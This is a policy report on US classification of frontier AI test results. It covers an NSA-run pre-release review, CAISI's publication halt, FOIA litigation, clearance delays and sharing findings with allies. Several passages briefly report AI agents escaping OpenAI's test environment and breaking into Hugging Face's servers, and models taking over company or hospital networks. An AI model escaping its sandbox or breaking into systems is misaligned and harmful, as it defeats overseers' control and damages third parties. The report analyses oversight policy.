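The categories therefore do little to limit secrecy about dangerous capabilities. The requirement that the government own, produce or control the information limits it much more. The order defines control as the originating agency's power to regulate access to information, so the government does not control a company's test log merely because it could demand a copy. Information produced for the government is a harder case. If the NSA asks a developer to run a test and report back, an official could argue that the company produced the result for the NSA. A developer that wants to stay free to publish would be wise to run its own tests first, with its own questions, and to keep dated records.

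The order also forbids officials from classifying information to conceal a violation of the law, inefficiency or an administrative error, to save a person or an agency from embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. They may not classify basic scientific research unless it clearly relates to national security. If government testers judged a model harmless and outside testers then watched it take over a company network, an official could not lawfully classify the government's result just to hide the mistake.

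These bans are hard to enforce because they depend on motive, and an official who wants to hide an error can usually find a security reason too. The people best placed to notice an abuse already have access to the information. The order encourages them to challenge classifications they think improper and forbids retribution against those who do. Outsiders can request a declassification review, but only if they know roughly which document to ask for.

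An official who classifies information must also choose a date or event that will end the secrecy. If the official cannot settle on an earlier date or event, the secrecy normally lasts ten years, or up to 25 for more sensitive information. Ten years would be far too long for most cyber findings, but the official could instead choose an event, such as the release of an open-weight model that passes the same test.

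### The order of 2 June

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create, with help from other agencies, a classified process for benchmarking advanced cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework under which developers could submit their models. The benchmarking process had to include a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

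A participating developer asks the government whether a model it is building is covered. The Director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director (who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House), the President's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Defense Department. NIST, CAISI's parent, helps design the process, but the Director does not have to consult it about individual models. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and they get early access so that they can secure critical infrastructure. The public may have to wait longer for the model than these partners do.

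The order directs the agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Its next sentence gives "such a determination" to the Director of the NSA without making clear which determination it means. The phrase more naturally refers to the decision that a model is covered, but Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, read it as letting the Director decide when to share the assessments. If Budd is right, a developer might need the NSA's permission to learn how its own model performed. Under either reading, the order does not entitle a developer to its result.

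Section 3 does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model, so a developer can legally ignore the whole process. However, Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* points out that the government can put pressure on developers through contracts, research funding and export controls. Anthropic had already faced such pressure when a Commerce Department directive on 12 June led it to suspend two of its models. Developers also cannot appeal the NSA's decision under the order, which creates no rights enforceable in court.

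Executive Order 14409 covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help novices grow a dangerous virus but was poor at attacking networks would not reach the order's threshold. An official could still classify a government test of the model's biological capabilities under the 2009 classification order, but Executive Order 14409 does not direct any agency to run one.

Secrecy also limits where testing can take place. ISOO's notice forbids agency staff to enter classified information into an AI system that is connected to the internet or to infrastructure outside the agency's control. Government testers therefore cannot send classified questions to a model through its ordinary public service. They need to use it in an environment approved for classified information, so the developer may have to hand over a copy of its most valuable property, the model's weights. The Congressional Research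 Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of many companies' models could attract attackers.

Three days after the order, President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), on the use of AI for national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff, and to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. It also directs the Defense and Energy Departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to help companies secure their data centres and AI technology, which could include joint testing.

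Joint tests would give officials more results that they could classify, possibly on subjects other than cyberattacks. The memorandum also worsens the agencies' conflict of interest. An agency that finds a model unusually good at breaking into networks may want to use it against foreign ones, which would give it a reason largely unrelated to public safety for keeping the finding secret. This is a reason to have someone else check the NSA's assessments, although it doesn't mean they will be wrong.

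### CAISI stops publishing

CAISI had published evaluations of AI models before the order, including one of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May. The instruction to stop publishing them became public on 9 June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who gave it. These officials presented it as a pause while agencies carried out the order. CAISI would continue to test models and work with other agencies. Some officials thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI already did.

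Despite the halt, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published their joint assessment of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities in July. Keeping it secret would have achieved little, because anyone could test the open-weight model and the British institute publishes its own findings.

In November CAISI was still not publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. By then it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records that Trump signed an order on 29 September replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence". The centre had no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally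 to a White House office.

Critics told the Associated Press that this arrangement could lead officials to alter or soften findings that the industry disliked. Others argued that being closer to the President might bring the centre more money and influence. Both could happen, but the critics' worry is more serious while the centre publishes nothing, because outsiders cannot compare the testers' conclusions with what the White House later says about a model.

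### The framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House did not publish it. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, so policymakers had expected to see some details, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). An official told Axios that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Agencies have no general duty to publish every unclassified document, and the order does not require them to publish this one.

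Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. Campus Technology, citing Politico, reports that they asked to keep running A/B tests (trials that compare two versions of a product) during development without government interference, and that the White House agreed. On 4 August officials went through the final text with a larger group of companies, including Meta and Nvidia. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a source who said only a handful of companies were in the room. Smaller developers could not object to terms they had not seen, although agencies often consult the businesses their rules will affect, and the big developers know best what testing involves.

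The public knows about the text only from people who attended those briefings. They told Axios that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either of the last two terms. This definition sounds broader than the order, which refers only to cyber capabilities, though the classified threshold may narrow it. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and the developer's own employees would have limited access. These restrictions could be expensive for a company that uses its newest model in its research, but they would also reduce the risk of an accident inside the company. That risk is real, since some of the AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests in July were running on an unreleased model.

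The framework leaves out open models and, according to Axios, states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after their release. Chinese developers would be unlikely to send their models to the NSA anyway. But excluding American open-weight models is hard to defend on security grounds. Their developers cannot withdraw them if a danger appears later, so testing before release matters more than it does for closed models. Nolan adds that some makers of open models would rather be included, because customers may prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

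### The records suit

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records, and agencies may refuse only under specific exemptions. On 7 August the nonprofit Protect Democracy used it to ask four agencies for the framework, the names of the participants, the terms of participation and the legal authority for the scheme. It asked for fast handling, received nothing and sued on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) states that the group was not seeking classified information and did not want the benchmark or the threshold.

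The group argued that because developers release new models every few weeks or months, a document released after years of litigation would describe rules that the government had already applied to several generations of models. It also compared the government's secrecy with the response to the July escape, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on what had gone wrong. The same day METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations, published their own account, based on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions. Other developers could use both reports to check their own test environments, but they could not tell whether the government looked for the same failure in its review.

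The White House science office released the first 132 pages of records in September. Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that officials had blacked out nearly everything except who took part in the conversation. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government on producing the records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that, despite the agreement, the administration declined on 30 October to hand over the key documents.

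Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list of the 30 records it withheld, which total 60 pages. One is the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another, also seven pages, is a draft executive order from May, which the government identified as the record dealing with its legal authority. The other 28 are messages to AI companies naming the trusted partners that could have a covered model before release. The earliest message is dated 25 June, so the government was approving partners about five weeks before it finished the framework.

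The most surprising ground for withholding the framework was the national security exemption, which applies only to properly classified information, because in August an official had implied that the framework was unclassified. Perhaps the official spoke imprecisely and a few passages, such as a reference to the threshold, were classified all along. In that case, anyone who saw those passages at the August briefings should have had a clearance. Or perhaps the government classified the document later. The 2009 order permits this even after a FOIA request arrives, but only one document at a time and with the involvement of the agency's head, deputy head or senior classification official. In its letter, the government predicted "grave damage" from disclosure, which does not quite match the wording for any of the three classification levels. The closest is Top Secret, which requires "exceptionally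 grave" damage.

The government also relied on exemptions for internal deliberations and for information protected by the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The deliberations exemption looks like a weak basis for withholding the framework, because courts generally do not let agencies use it to hide a policy they have adopted, and officials had shown this one to outside companies. The government could reply that a voluntary framework is not a binding policy. It has a better case for withholding the partners' names, which it says come from confidential customer lists. Thieves could also use a list of organisations holding a powerful hacking model to decide where to look for it, but that risk does not justify withholding the criteria for choosing those organisations.

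In early November, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds. Judges usually give considerable weight to an agency's explanation of why something is classified, so Protect Democracy may have more success challenging the other exemptions. If only parts of the framework are classified, FOIA requires the government to release whatever it can reasonably separate from them, but the government says it cannot separate anything.

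### The administration's reasons

Gizmodo reported that the June halt came amid concern that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. That concern is a good reason to withhold test questions and elicitation methods, but a much less convincing reason to withhold seven pages on procedure. Campus Technology accepts that the concern may justify a classified benchmark.

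A pause also made sense while the agencies built the new benchmark, because CAISI might otherwise have published questions or methods that the NSA wanted to use in secret. That reason was weaker after the agencies met their deadline on 1 August, but the pause had lasted five months by the time the Associated Press reported on it in November.

The White House has also played down the scheme's importance. In a statement quoted by PBS, it said "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models", because that would chill free speech and innovation. On this view, the framework is more like a set of private agreements than a regulation, and the public has no more right to read it than any other confidential contract. The scheme's effect on organizations beyond the companies that signed up weakens this comparison, since it also determines which hospitals, banks and software firms can use a powerful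 defensive tool first.

### Objections in Congress

Some of the administration's critics accept classified testing but want more publication alongside it. Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and the President's science adviser on 26 June, praising the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" and agreeing that foreign theft of AI technology was a real risk. He asked them to let CAISI continue its work and publish its research "to the extent possible". His main argument was that researchers and companies build on CAISI's published findings, and that its reports on security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

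In a letter of 13 August, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained of reports that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). In its AI Action Plan, the administration had told CAISI to study this and publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna asked the Commerce Secretary to justify the block on CAISI's reports and to say whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda.

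Khanna's example is harder for the administration to answer. A report that a chatbot repeats the Chinese government's account of Tiananmen Square does not help an attacker, and ordinary users need it most. The halt apparently covered such findings along with the dangerous ones, unless officials had another reason for leaving them out. Khanna set a deadline of 1 September for a reply. In November the White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

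In a letter of 3 August, five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner and Mark Kelly, called for a public framework. They asked the administration to explain how it would judge models, which agencies would decide and how a developer could appeal. They wanted the reply to be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary. This is a sensible compromise, since the annex could hold the benchmark and the threshold. The senators also warned, according to Campus Technology, that unpredictable restrictions on American models might push customers towards Chinese ones.

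Groups on both the right and the left pressed for publication. Semafor reported in September that more than two dozen organisations had asked the White House to release the framework. The signatories to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) include Public Citizen, a consumer group, and the R Street Institute, which favours free markets. The signatories probably disagree about how strict the rules should be. Adam Thierer of R Street feared a burdensome licensing system, while Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted enforceable rules and argued that a rulebook known only to tech companies "doesn't work". Without access to the framework, neither side could judge whether its rules were too strict or too weak.

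Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Protect Democracy's page on the case, raises a more political concern. He writes that the administration has used regulation to make companies compete for favourable treatment, and has retaliated against AI companies that limited how it could use their technology. The 2009 order forbids classifying information to restrain competition. But if a company lost business because the government rejected one of its customers as a trusted partner, it could hardly prove that motive without seeing the criteria.

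### Who checks the NSA?

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the Director of the NSA has authority both to set the standard for a covered model and to decide whether a model meets it. No expert outside the process can catch an error. For example, if the benchmark missed an important kind of attack, the NSA would use the same benchmark to conclude that a dangerous model fell below the threshold.

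Liu would keep the benchmark classified and bring in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already work for the Defense Department, have secure facilities and know both AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

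This is the most practical of the proposed reforms, because it would provide a check on the secret tests without making them public. Its weakness is that the research centres are independent of the developers but not of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which sponsors several of the centres, and a centre that wants another contract may hesitate to tell the department that the benchmark is poor. The plan would work better if the assessors also reported to the congressional intelligence committees, whose members can see classified material. An extra assessor would also use up some of the 30-day review. Liu thinks the delay would be manageable, and the centres could do much of the work by checking the benchmark before a model arrives.

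The administration has not announced anything similar. In October it created the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. Trump said the force would reach out to consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). That is a different job from checking test results. Its members would not be independent checkers either, because Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and Bessent's department helped to design the framework. Trump has also commissioned a report on AI risks from his council of science advisers, who might be better placed to question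 the methods.

Congress could change the arrangement by statute. Representative Lori Trahan sponsors the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put oversight of frontier AI under civilian leadership. She told Nolan that this oversight belongs where it "can be seen and questioned". The Congressional Research Service also lists a 2025 bill that would require evaluations of some models before release, and a 2026 draft that includes security testing. But moving the work to a civilian agency would not by itself make the results public, since CAISI is a civilian unit and stopped publishing when officials told it to. Congress would also have to specify which findings the agency must publish, and how soon.

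## Sharing classified findings with rival developers

Suppose the NSA finds in a classified test that developer A's new model can break into hospital networks without human help, and an official classifies the finding as Secret. Developer B is training a similar model and would want to check it for the same capability before release. The classification rules do not forbid the NSA from telling B, but the people at B who receive the finding must qualify for access, and in most cases the company must qualify too.

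### The ordinary route

B needs a sponsor for its facility clearance, but it does not have to sell the government anything. The Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the main rule for companies that handle classified information, defines "classified contract" to include any agreement that requires access to such information. A testing agreement with CAISI or the NSA might therefore be enough. If A is already a cleared contractor, it could in principle sponsor B, but would have little reason to help a competitor.

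The government then checks whether a foreign investor could use shares, contracts or board seats to influence B's management in a way that might expose classified information. If so, B is ineligible until it has dealt with the influence to the government's satisfaction. One way to do this is a proxy agreement, under which cleared American citizens vote the foreign owner's shares. An AI company that had raised a lot of money from a foreign state's investment fund might have to negotiate such terms before the NSA could share classified findings with it.

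The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) vets people and companies for the Defense Department. It is building a system intended to vet 90% of companies within 14 days of receiving their paperwork and the rest within 30 days. Jones reports in *Getting a Facility Clearance* that the agency was returning 67% of applications as incomplete as of December 2025, and that it publishes no processing time.

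Once B has its facility clearance, each employee must still qualify individually, and the need to know may be the hardest condition to meet. B must determine that access is essential to a task under its agreement with the government, so who qualifies depends on how that agreement is worded. If it made B responsible for testing its own model for the skill and reporting to the NSA, the engineers who ran the tests would clearly meet this condition. The engineers who retrained the model would have a weaker case unless the agreement also covered repairs.

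B cannot prepare by getting a large team cleared in advance, because the NISPOM requires companies to request as few clearances as they can and forbids them to build a "cache of cleared employees". This limits how many people hold secrets, but it works poorly for AI because a developer cannot know which specialists it will need for the next finding.

B's staff also need somewhere to read the finding, which may have to be a government office if B has no approved storage. Any notes or tests based on it must stay on approved systems, so an engineer could not paste the finding into B's ordinary code repository or ask a commercial chatbot about it. In March, NISPPAC (2026), the government's advisory committee on industrial security, heard about a cheaper option in which small contractors and universities can do classified work on a service provider's systems instead of building their own facilities.

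### Permits for nuclear information

A finding about enriching uranium would probably be Restricted Data, and B could apply to the Energy Department for an access permit. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Permits for Access to Restricted Data* (1976) limits these permits to civil uses of atomic energy. They do not cover weapon designs or Top Secret information, and non-citizens cannot apply. Even with a permit, each employee needs the department's authorisation. The holder must also waive compensation for any secrecy order the government imposes on an invention that results from the data.

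The permits would suit AI developers better than the ordinary rules in one respect, because an applicant does not have to show that it is helping the government. It has to show that it could use the data in its own business and, for most Secret data, that its business needs the data. A similar permit for cyber or biological findings would settle whether a developer that wants to fix its own product has a need to know.

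### How long clearances take

ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reports that in DCSA's latest 2026 figures, initial clearances for industry took an average of 197 days for Secret and 243 days for Top Secret. Older figures are lower partly because they leave out the slowest tenth of cases. The table includes two sets of these older figures for comparison, from ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026) and the Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q2)*.

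| Cases measured | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Industry, all cases, latest 2026 figures | 197 days | 243 days |
| Industry, fastest 90%, early fiscal 2026 | 156 days | 227 days |
| Whole executive branch, fastest 90%, early fiscal 2026 | 92 days | 205 days |

AI may shorten the waits. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, quotes a DCSA official who said the agency was trying to have AI make "little tiny decisions" and bring the results to a human. But the background investigation is no longer the longest stage. It took 59 of the 197 days for an average Secret clearance, while the decision that followed took 117. Even if AI eliminated the investigation time, the average would still be 138 days. Demand is also rising. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* shows that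 DCSA's pending investigations grew from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year.

People who are not US citizens can rarely get access. Under the NISPOM, the government may grant a non-citizen a "limited access authorization" if a specific contract urgently needs that person's unusual skills and no suitable citizen is readily available. This never covers Top Secret information, Restricted Data, intelligence information or anything the government has not approved for release to the person's own country. A Chinese researcher at B would have almost no chance of reading the finding, even if they were the company's best expert on the dangerous capability.

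### Faster routes

The NSA could brief a few people at B directly. The NISPOM leaves agencies free to give individuals access outside the industrial security programme, under the general orders on classified information. B's chief executive and head of safety could hear the finding without a facility clearance for the company, though they would still have to meet the conditions in those orders. In an emergency, the 2009 classification order lets an agency head waive even the eligibility requirement if this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. An attack already under way on hospitals would probably qualify, but a skill that B's model might acquire next month probably would not.

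The government can also grant temporary clearances while it completes its investigations. They last up to a year and go only to citizens about whom it has found nothing adverse. A temporary Secret clearance does not cover Restricted Data. Companies can receive interim clearances too. *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets an agency request a limited clearance for one narrow purpose if it describes a compelling need and formally accepts the risk.

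The Department of Homeland Security runs a separate programme for sharing classified cyber information with operators of critical infrastructure. The department decides who is eligible and does much of the work that a company's own security officer would do. Hospitals and power companies are the obvious participants. An AI developer would less clearly qualify, even though its model might be the source of the threat to those operators.

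### Forty people at developer B

This example assumes that 40 people at B would have to act on the finding, including executives, the engineers who train and test the model, and the staff who build its safeguards. Four are citizens who still hold Secret eligibility from earlier jobs, 22 are citizens who have never had a clearance, and 14 are not citizens. These numbers are invented, and a real developer's mix could be quite different. The example also assumes that all 40 have a need to know and that nobody receives a limited access authorisation.

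If B already has a facility clearance, it can tell the four cleared people almost immediately, because the Performance Accountability Council reports that accepting existing vetting takes up to about two days within the Defense Department. The average wait for a clearance is 197 days, so perhaps half of the other 22 citizens would have one after six months. If B has no facility clearance, it may still have nobody with access by then, because its senior manager and security officials need their own clearances before the company can get a facility clearance.

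| Route | People at B who may know after one month | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| Facility clearance in place, ordinary personnel clearances | 4 | About 15 |
| Facility clearance in place, quick temporary clearances | Up to 26 | Up to 26 |
| No facility clearance, ordinary process | 0 | Probably 0 |
| Direct briefing of three executives | 3 | 3 |
| Unclassified extract | 40 | 40 |

A Top Secret marking would make most of these numbers worse. The Secret clearances that four people hold would no longer be enough, and few of the others would finish the clearance process within six months.

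These waits are too long for B to act in time. If B is at the frontier, its model could have the same skill within weeks. If B is as far behind as the best open-weight developers, its model might take four to seven months. On the ordinary route, B's model could be breaking into simulated hospitals before most of B's team were allowed to know that A's model could.

B's own testers might find the skill first. B could then tell all 40 people about the result, including the 14 non-citizens, if it could show that the testers had not worked from the NSA's report. This gives B a perverse incentive to keep its best testers out of the classified briefing.

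### What a cleared employee cannot do

Suppose one of B's engineers has a clearance and has read the finding. She cannot discuss it with an uncleared colleague, even if that colleague designed the part of the model that needs changing. She also cannot discuss it with a cleared colleague who works on something else, because he has no need to know.

She can propose changes to a training plan but cannot give the real reason. If she asked her team to remove a set of network intrusion exercises from the training data, they would ask why and might reasonably refuse to delay a costly training run on her word alone. If they agreed, they might guess the reason. The best solution is for B to tighten its general rules, for example by requiring a network attack test before every release. Staff could follow such a rule without knowing what prompted it.

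She also cannot put the finding in B's public risk report, because her text would have to be marked Secret. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classification*, contractors are to use a classified addendum where possible, but only cleared people with a need to know could read the addendum. The public version might then be misleading. If a colleague had written that B knew of no evidence that current models could attack hospitals, the engineer would know the sentence was false, but she could only ask him to delete it without telling him why.

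The finding would still be classified if a newspaper published it. B would have to keep protecting its copy and notify the government if an employee downloaded the leaked version. B can challenge a classification it considers unnecessary, but the process is slow. If the agency has not answered after 60 days, B must ask the office that oversees its clearance for help. If B has no response after 120 days, it can appeal to an interagency panel, but by then its model might well have the skill.

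### Unclassified extracts

The only route in the table that reaches all 40 people is an unclassified extract, which intelligence agencies call a tearline. The author of a classified report writes a second version without the sensitive details, originally placed below a line where the reader could tear the page. For the hospital finding, it might read:

*Government testers have found that at least one current AI model can break into a simulated hospital network without human help. Developers of models with similar coding ability should test for this before release.*

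The extract leaves out A's name, the score, the elicitation method and the flaws the model exploited. B can still decide to run a test, and its engineers can discuss the reason openly. The extract would be more useful if it also stated roughly how much computing power the testers used, because B might otherwise stop testing too early. That detail would also help attackers a little, so the NSA would have to judge whether to include it.

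*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, compares two ways to warn AI companies about spies and hackers: security clearances and tearlines, which are extracts of classified reports written for wider release. Clearances allow closer collaboration, but they limit who inside a company can hear the warning, and some material requires a specially secured room. Tearlines avoid both problems. However, people interviewed for the report complained that information from the government was sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on. An extract stating only that "advanced models may pose cyber risks" would also be too vague to act on.

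Agencies sometimes publish useful warnings. Mitch and colleagues cite a 2023 alert in which several federal agencies jointly warned critical infrastructure companies about Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers. A warning about an AI capability should be easier to write, because the government can usually explain what a model did without exposing a spy or an intercepted message.

B's engineer could not write the extract, since contractors have no authority to declassify anything. The best time to write one is when an official first classifies the finding, because the official must decide then what makes it sensitive and could draft the unclassified version the same day. If the NSA did not want to publish the extract online, it could share it with developers under a nondisclosure agreement, which could also cover B's non-citizens, subject to any export controls.

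A might object that even an anonymous extract would damage its business, since competitors could probably guess whose model it described. The concern is reasonable if the model is unreleased, because the extract might reveal when A plans to launch it. The NSA could partly address this by waiting to share the extract until it had tested several models, but only if the other tests were due soon.

### An early-warning system

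In June 2024, policy researchers proposed a permanent system for passing on such warnings. It borrows from software security, where people who discover a flaw often tell the maker privately and allow time for a fix before they publish. Developers, outside testers and whistleblowers would report dangerous capabilities to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator would sort the reports and send the important ones to "defenders", mainly federal agencies but also companies and other groups that could reduce the danger.

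The researchers wanted Congress to create the coordinator, support it with mandatory reporting and give it about $8 million a year. They expected 100 to 1,000 reports annually. Separate working groups would handle cyberattacks, biological weapons and other dangers, so the coordinator could alert everyone concerned at once. It would collect only the information it needed to direct each report to the right group.

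In a hypothetical example of the system, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA. CISA confirms the result and informs the National Security Council. Meanwhile, the developer tightens its security, and agencies then use the model to find flaws for infrastructure operators to fix. A year later, a hostile country builds a comparable model, but its attacks achieve very little.

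This is a persuasive case for warning defenders early, but a year of warning looks too optimistic given how quickly open-weight models have caught up in cyber skills. The proposal also does less for rival developers than for defenders. It includes AI companies among those who could respond, but notes that they hesitate to share test results with each other. They fear losing trade secrets and are unsure whether sharing would break competition law. A government coordinator could ease both worries by removing the names and sending every developer the same warning.

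Parts of the system now exist. CAISI can do the testing, and trusted partners under the June 2026 order get the model itself, which is better than a report for finding flaws. But the order gives rival developers no right to a warning, and the Biden order that required some developers to report test results no longer applies. Mitch and colleagues note that the administration's July 2025 plan proposed an information-sharing centre for AI security. They suggest that it could operate inside the existing centre for the information technology industry, and that a single agency should be the companies' contact.

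The agencies would also need enough cleared staff of their own. CISA, which the 2024 proposal gave the lead on cyber threats, had roughly 250 prospective hires waiting for clearances in September 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

### Large companies and small circles

Clearances favour large companies. A company that already sells to the Pentagon has a sponsor, security officers, approved rooms and some cleared engineers. Mitch and colleagues point out that Google already handles classified data, while newer developers may lack the facilities. A start-up would have to find the money and staff for all this before knowing whether the government had anything useful to share. The first company to hear about a classified finding would also gain commercially, because it would learn what a competitor's model could do and perhaps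 how testers had got the model to do it.

Officials created a similar divide over the 2026 framework by explaining its unpublished text only to invited companies, such as Meta and Nvidia. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported industry fears that companies left out of the briefing might not join because they knew too little about what they would be agreeing to. Officials told the invited companies that they still planned a public event to promote the framework. A company that stays out will probably have fewer contacts with the officials who could sponsor its clearance or warn it about a finding.

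Supporters of clearances reply that telling fewer people is safer. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, independently of the others. If four people know, the chance of at least one leak is about 4%. If all 40 people at B know, it is about 33%, and if ten developers each tell 40 people, it is about 98%. The true risk per person may be far lower, but the chance of a leak still rises with the number of people who know. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so excluding most start-ups might do little harm.

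That risk matters for a working attack or an elicitation method, but a leak of the two-sentence extract would do little harm. Small companies matter as well as frontier developers, because a start-up could produce the same dangerous skill by adding tools and extra training to an open-weight model.

The government should therefore send the extract on the same day to every developer that might need it, whether or not the developer has a clearance or has joined the framework. Large companies would still have an advantage in getting the classified details. To reduce that advantage, an agency could sponsor smaller developers whose models come close to the threshold and pay for their access to a shared secure facility.

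## Sharing findings with allied governments and foreign regulators

Hospitals in Manchester and Munich run much of the same software as hospitals in Ohio, so foreign governments also need a warning when an American model can attack it. Officials may find it easier to share a classified finding with an ally than with an American start-up, because allied governments clear their own staff and the United States generally accepts those clearances under its security agreements. Allied staff therefore don't have to wait months for an American clearance.

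### How American secrets cross borders

An agency that classifies a finding can also mark which foreigners may see it. NOFORN, short for "not releasable to foreign nationals", excludes even close allies. REL TO, followed by country codes, allows release to the countries named, often Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Intelligence agencies use these markings most, so many of the NSA's AI findings will probably carry them. If a classified document has neither marking, an official responsible for foreign disclosure must still approve it before it is shared with a foreign government. For military information, that official must conclude that sharing would benefit the United States and that the recipient would protect the information about as well as the United States does.

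General security agreements set the terms for sharing classified information. The United States has them with dozens of governments, including a 1961 agreement with Britain. The recipient typically promises to protect the information, to use it only for the agreed purpose, and not to pass it to a third country without permission. The agreements don't require either side to share anything. AISI published a British-German statement on AI security in June 2026, but British officials still could not give Germany a classified American finding without American consent.

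The EU has had its own agreement with the United States on protecting classified information since 2007, and it covers the European Commission. Cleared staff in the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, could therefore receive a Secret finding if American officials approved the release. If a state has no agreement, officials can make a special exception or send an unclassified warning. They sometimes warn even hostile states, as when the United States alerted Iran and Russia in early 2024 to terrorist attacks being planned on their soil.

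Sharing Restricted Data requires a separate agreement under the Atomic Energy Act. The President must approve the agreement, and Congress has time to block it. The Act allows the government to share weapon designs only with a country that has already made substantial progress in developing nuclear weapons. Britain receives weapon designs under a 1958 agreement on mutual defence. NATO has a narrower agreement that covers matters such as planning and training.

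| Finding | Britain | European Commission | State with no agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret cyber score, approved for release | Yes | Yes | Only by special exception |
| The same score marked NOFORN | Not unless the agency changes the marking | Not unless the agency changes the marking | Not unless the agency changes the marking |
| Bomb design written by a model (Restricted Data) | Possibly, under the 1958 agreement | No | No |
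| Unclassified extract | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The 1958 US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement was meant to help the two countries' nuclear weapons programmes, so Britain's weapons scientists might receive the design under it, but AISI's testers probably would not. This is an inference from the agreement's purpose.

### Joint testing with Britain

American and British testers have mostly worked together without using any of these rules, because they intended to publish. In April 2024 the two governments' institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share research and access to models. They tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the joint evaluations that November and December respectively. By September 2025 both institutes were helping Anthropic and OpenAI find weaknesses in the companies' safeguards, according to AISI's *How we're working with frontier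 AI developers to improve model security*.

The partnership became less visible in 2026 but did not end. AISI's list of publications up to late October shows one joint test with CAISI that year, the July assessment of Kimi K3. A letter from Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP quotes the joint conclusion that Kimi K3's safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development". AISI published its tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on its own. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) still listed the American centre, under its new name, as a partner.

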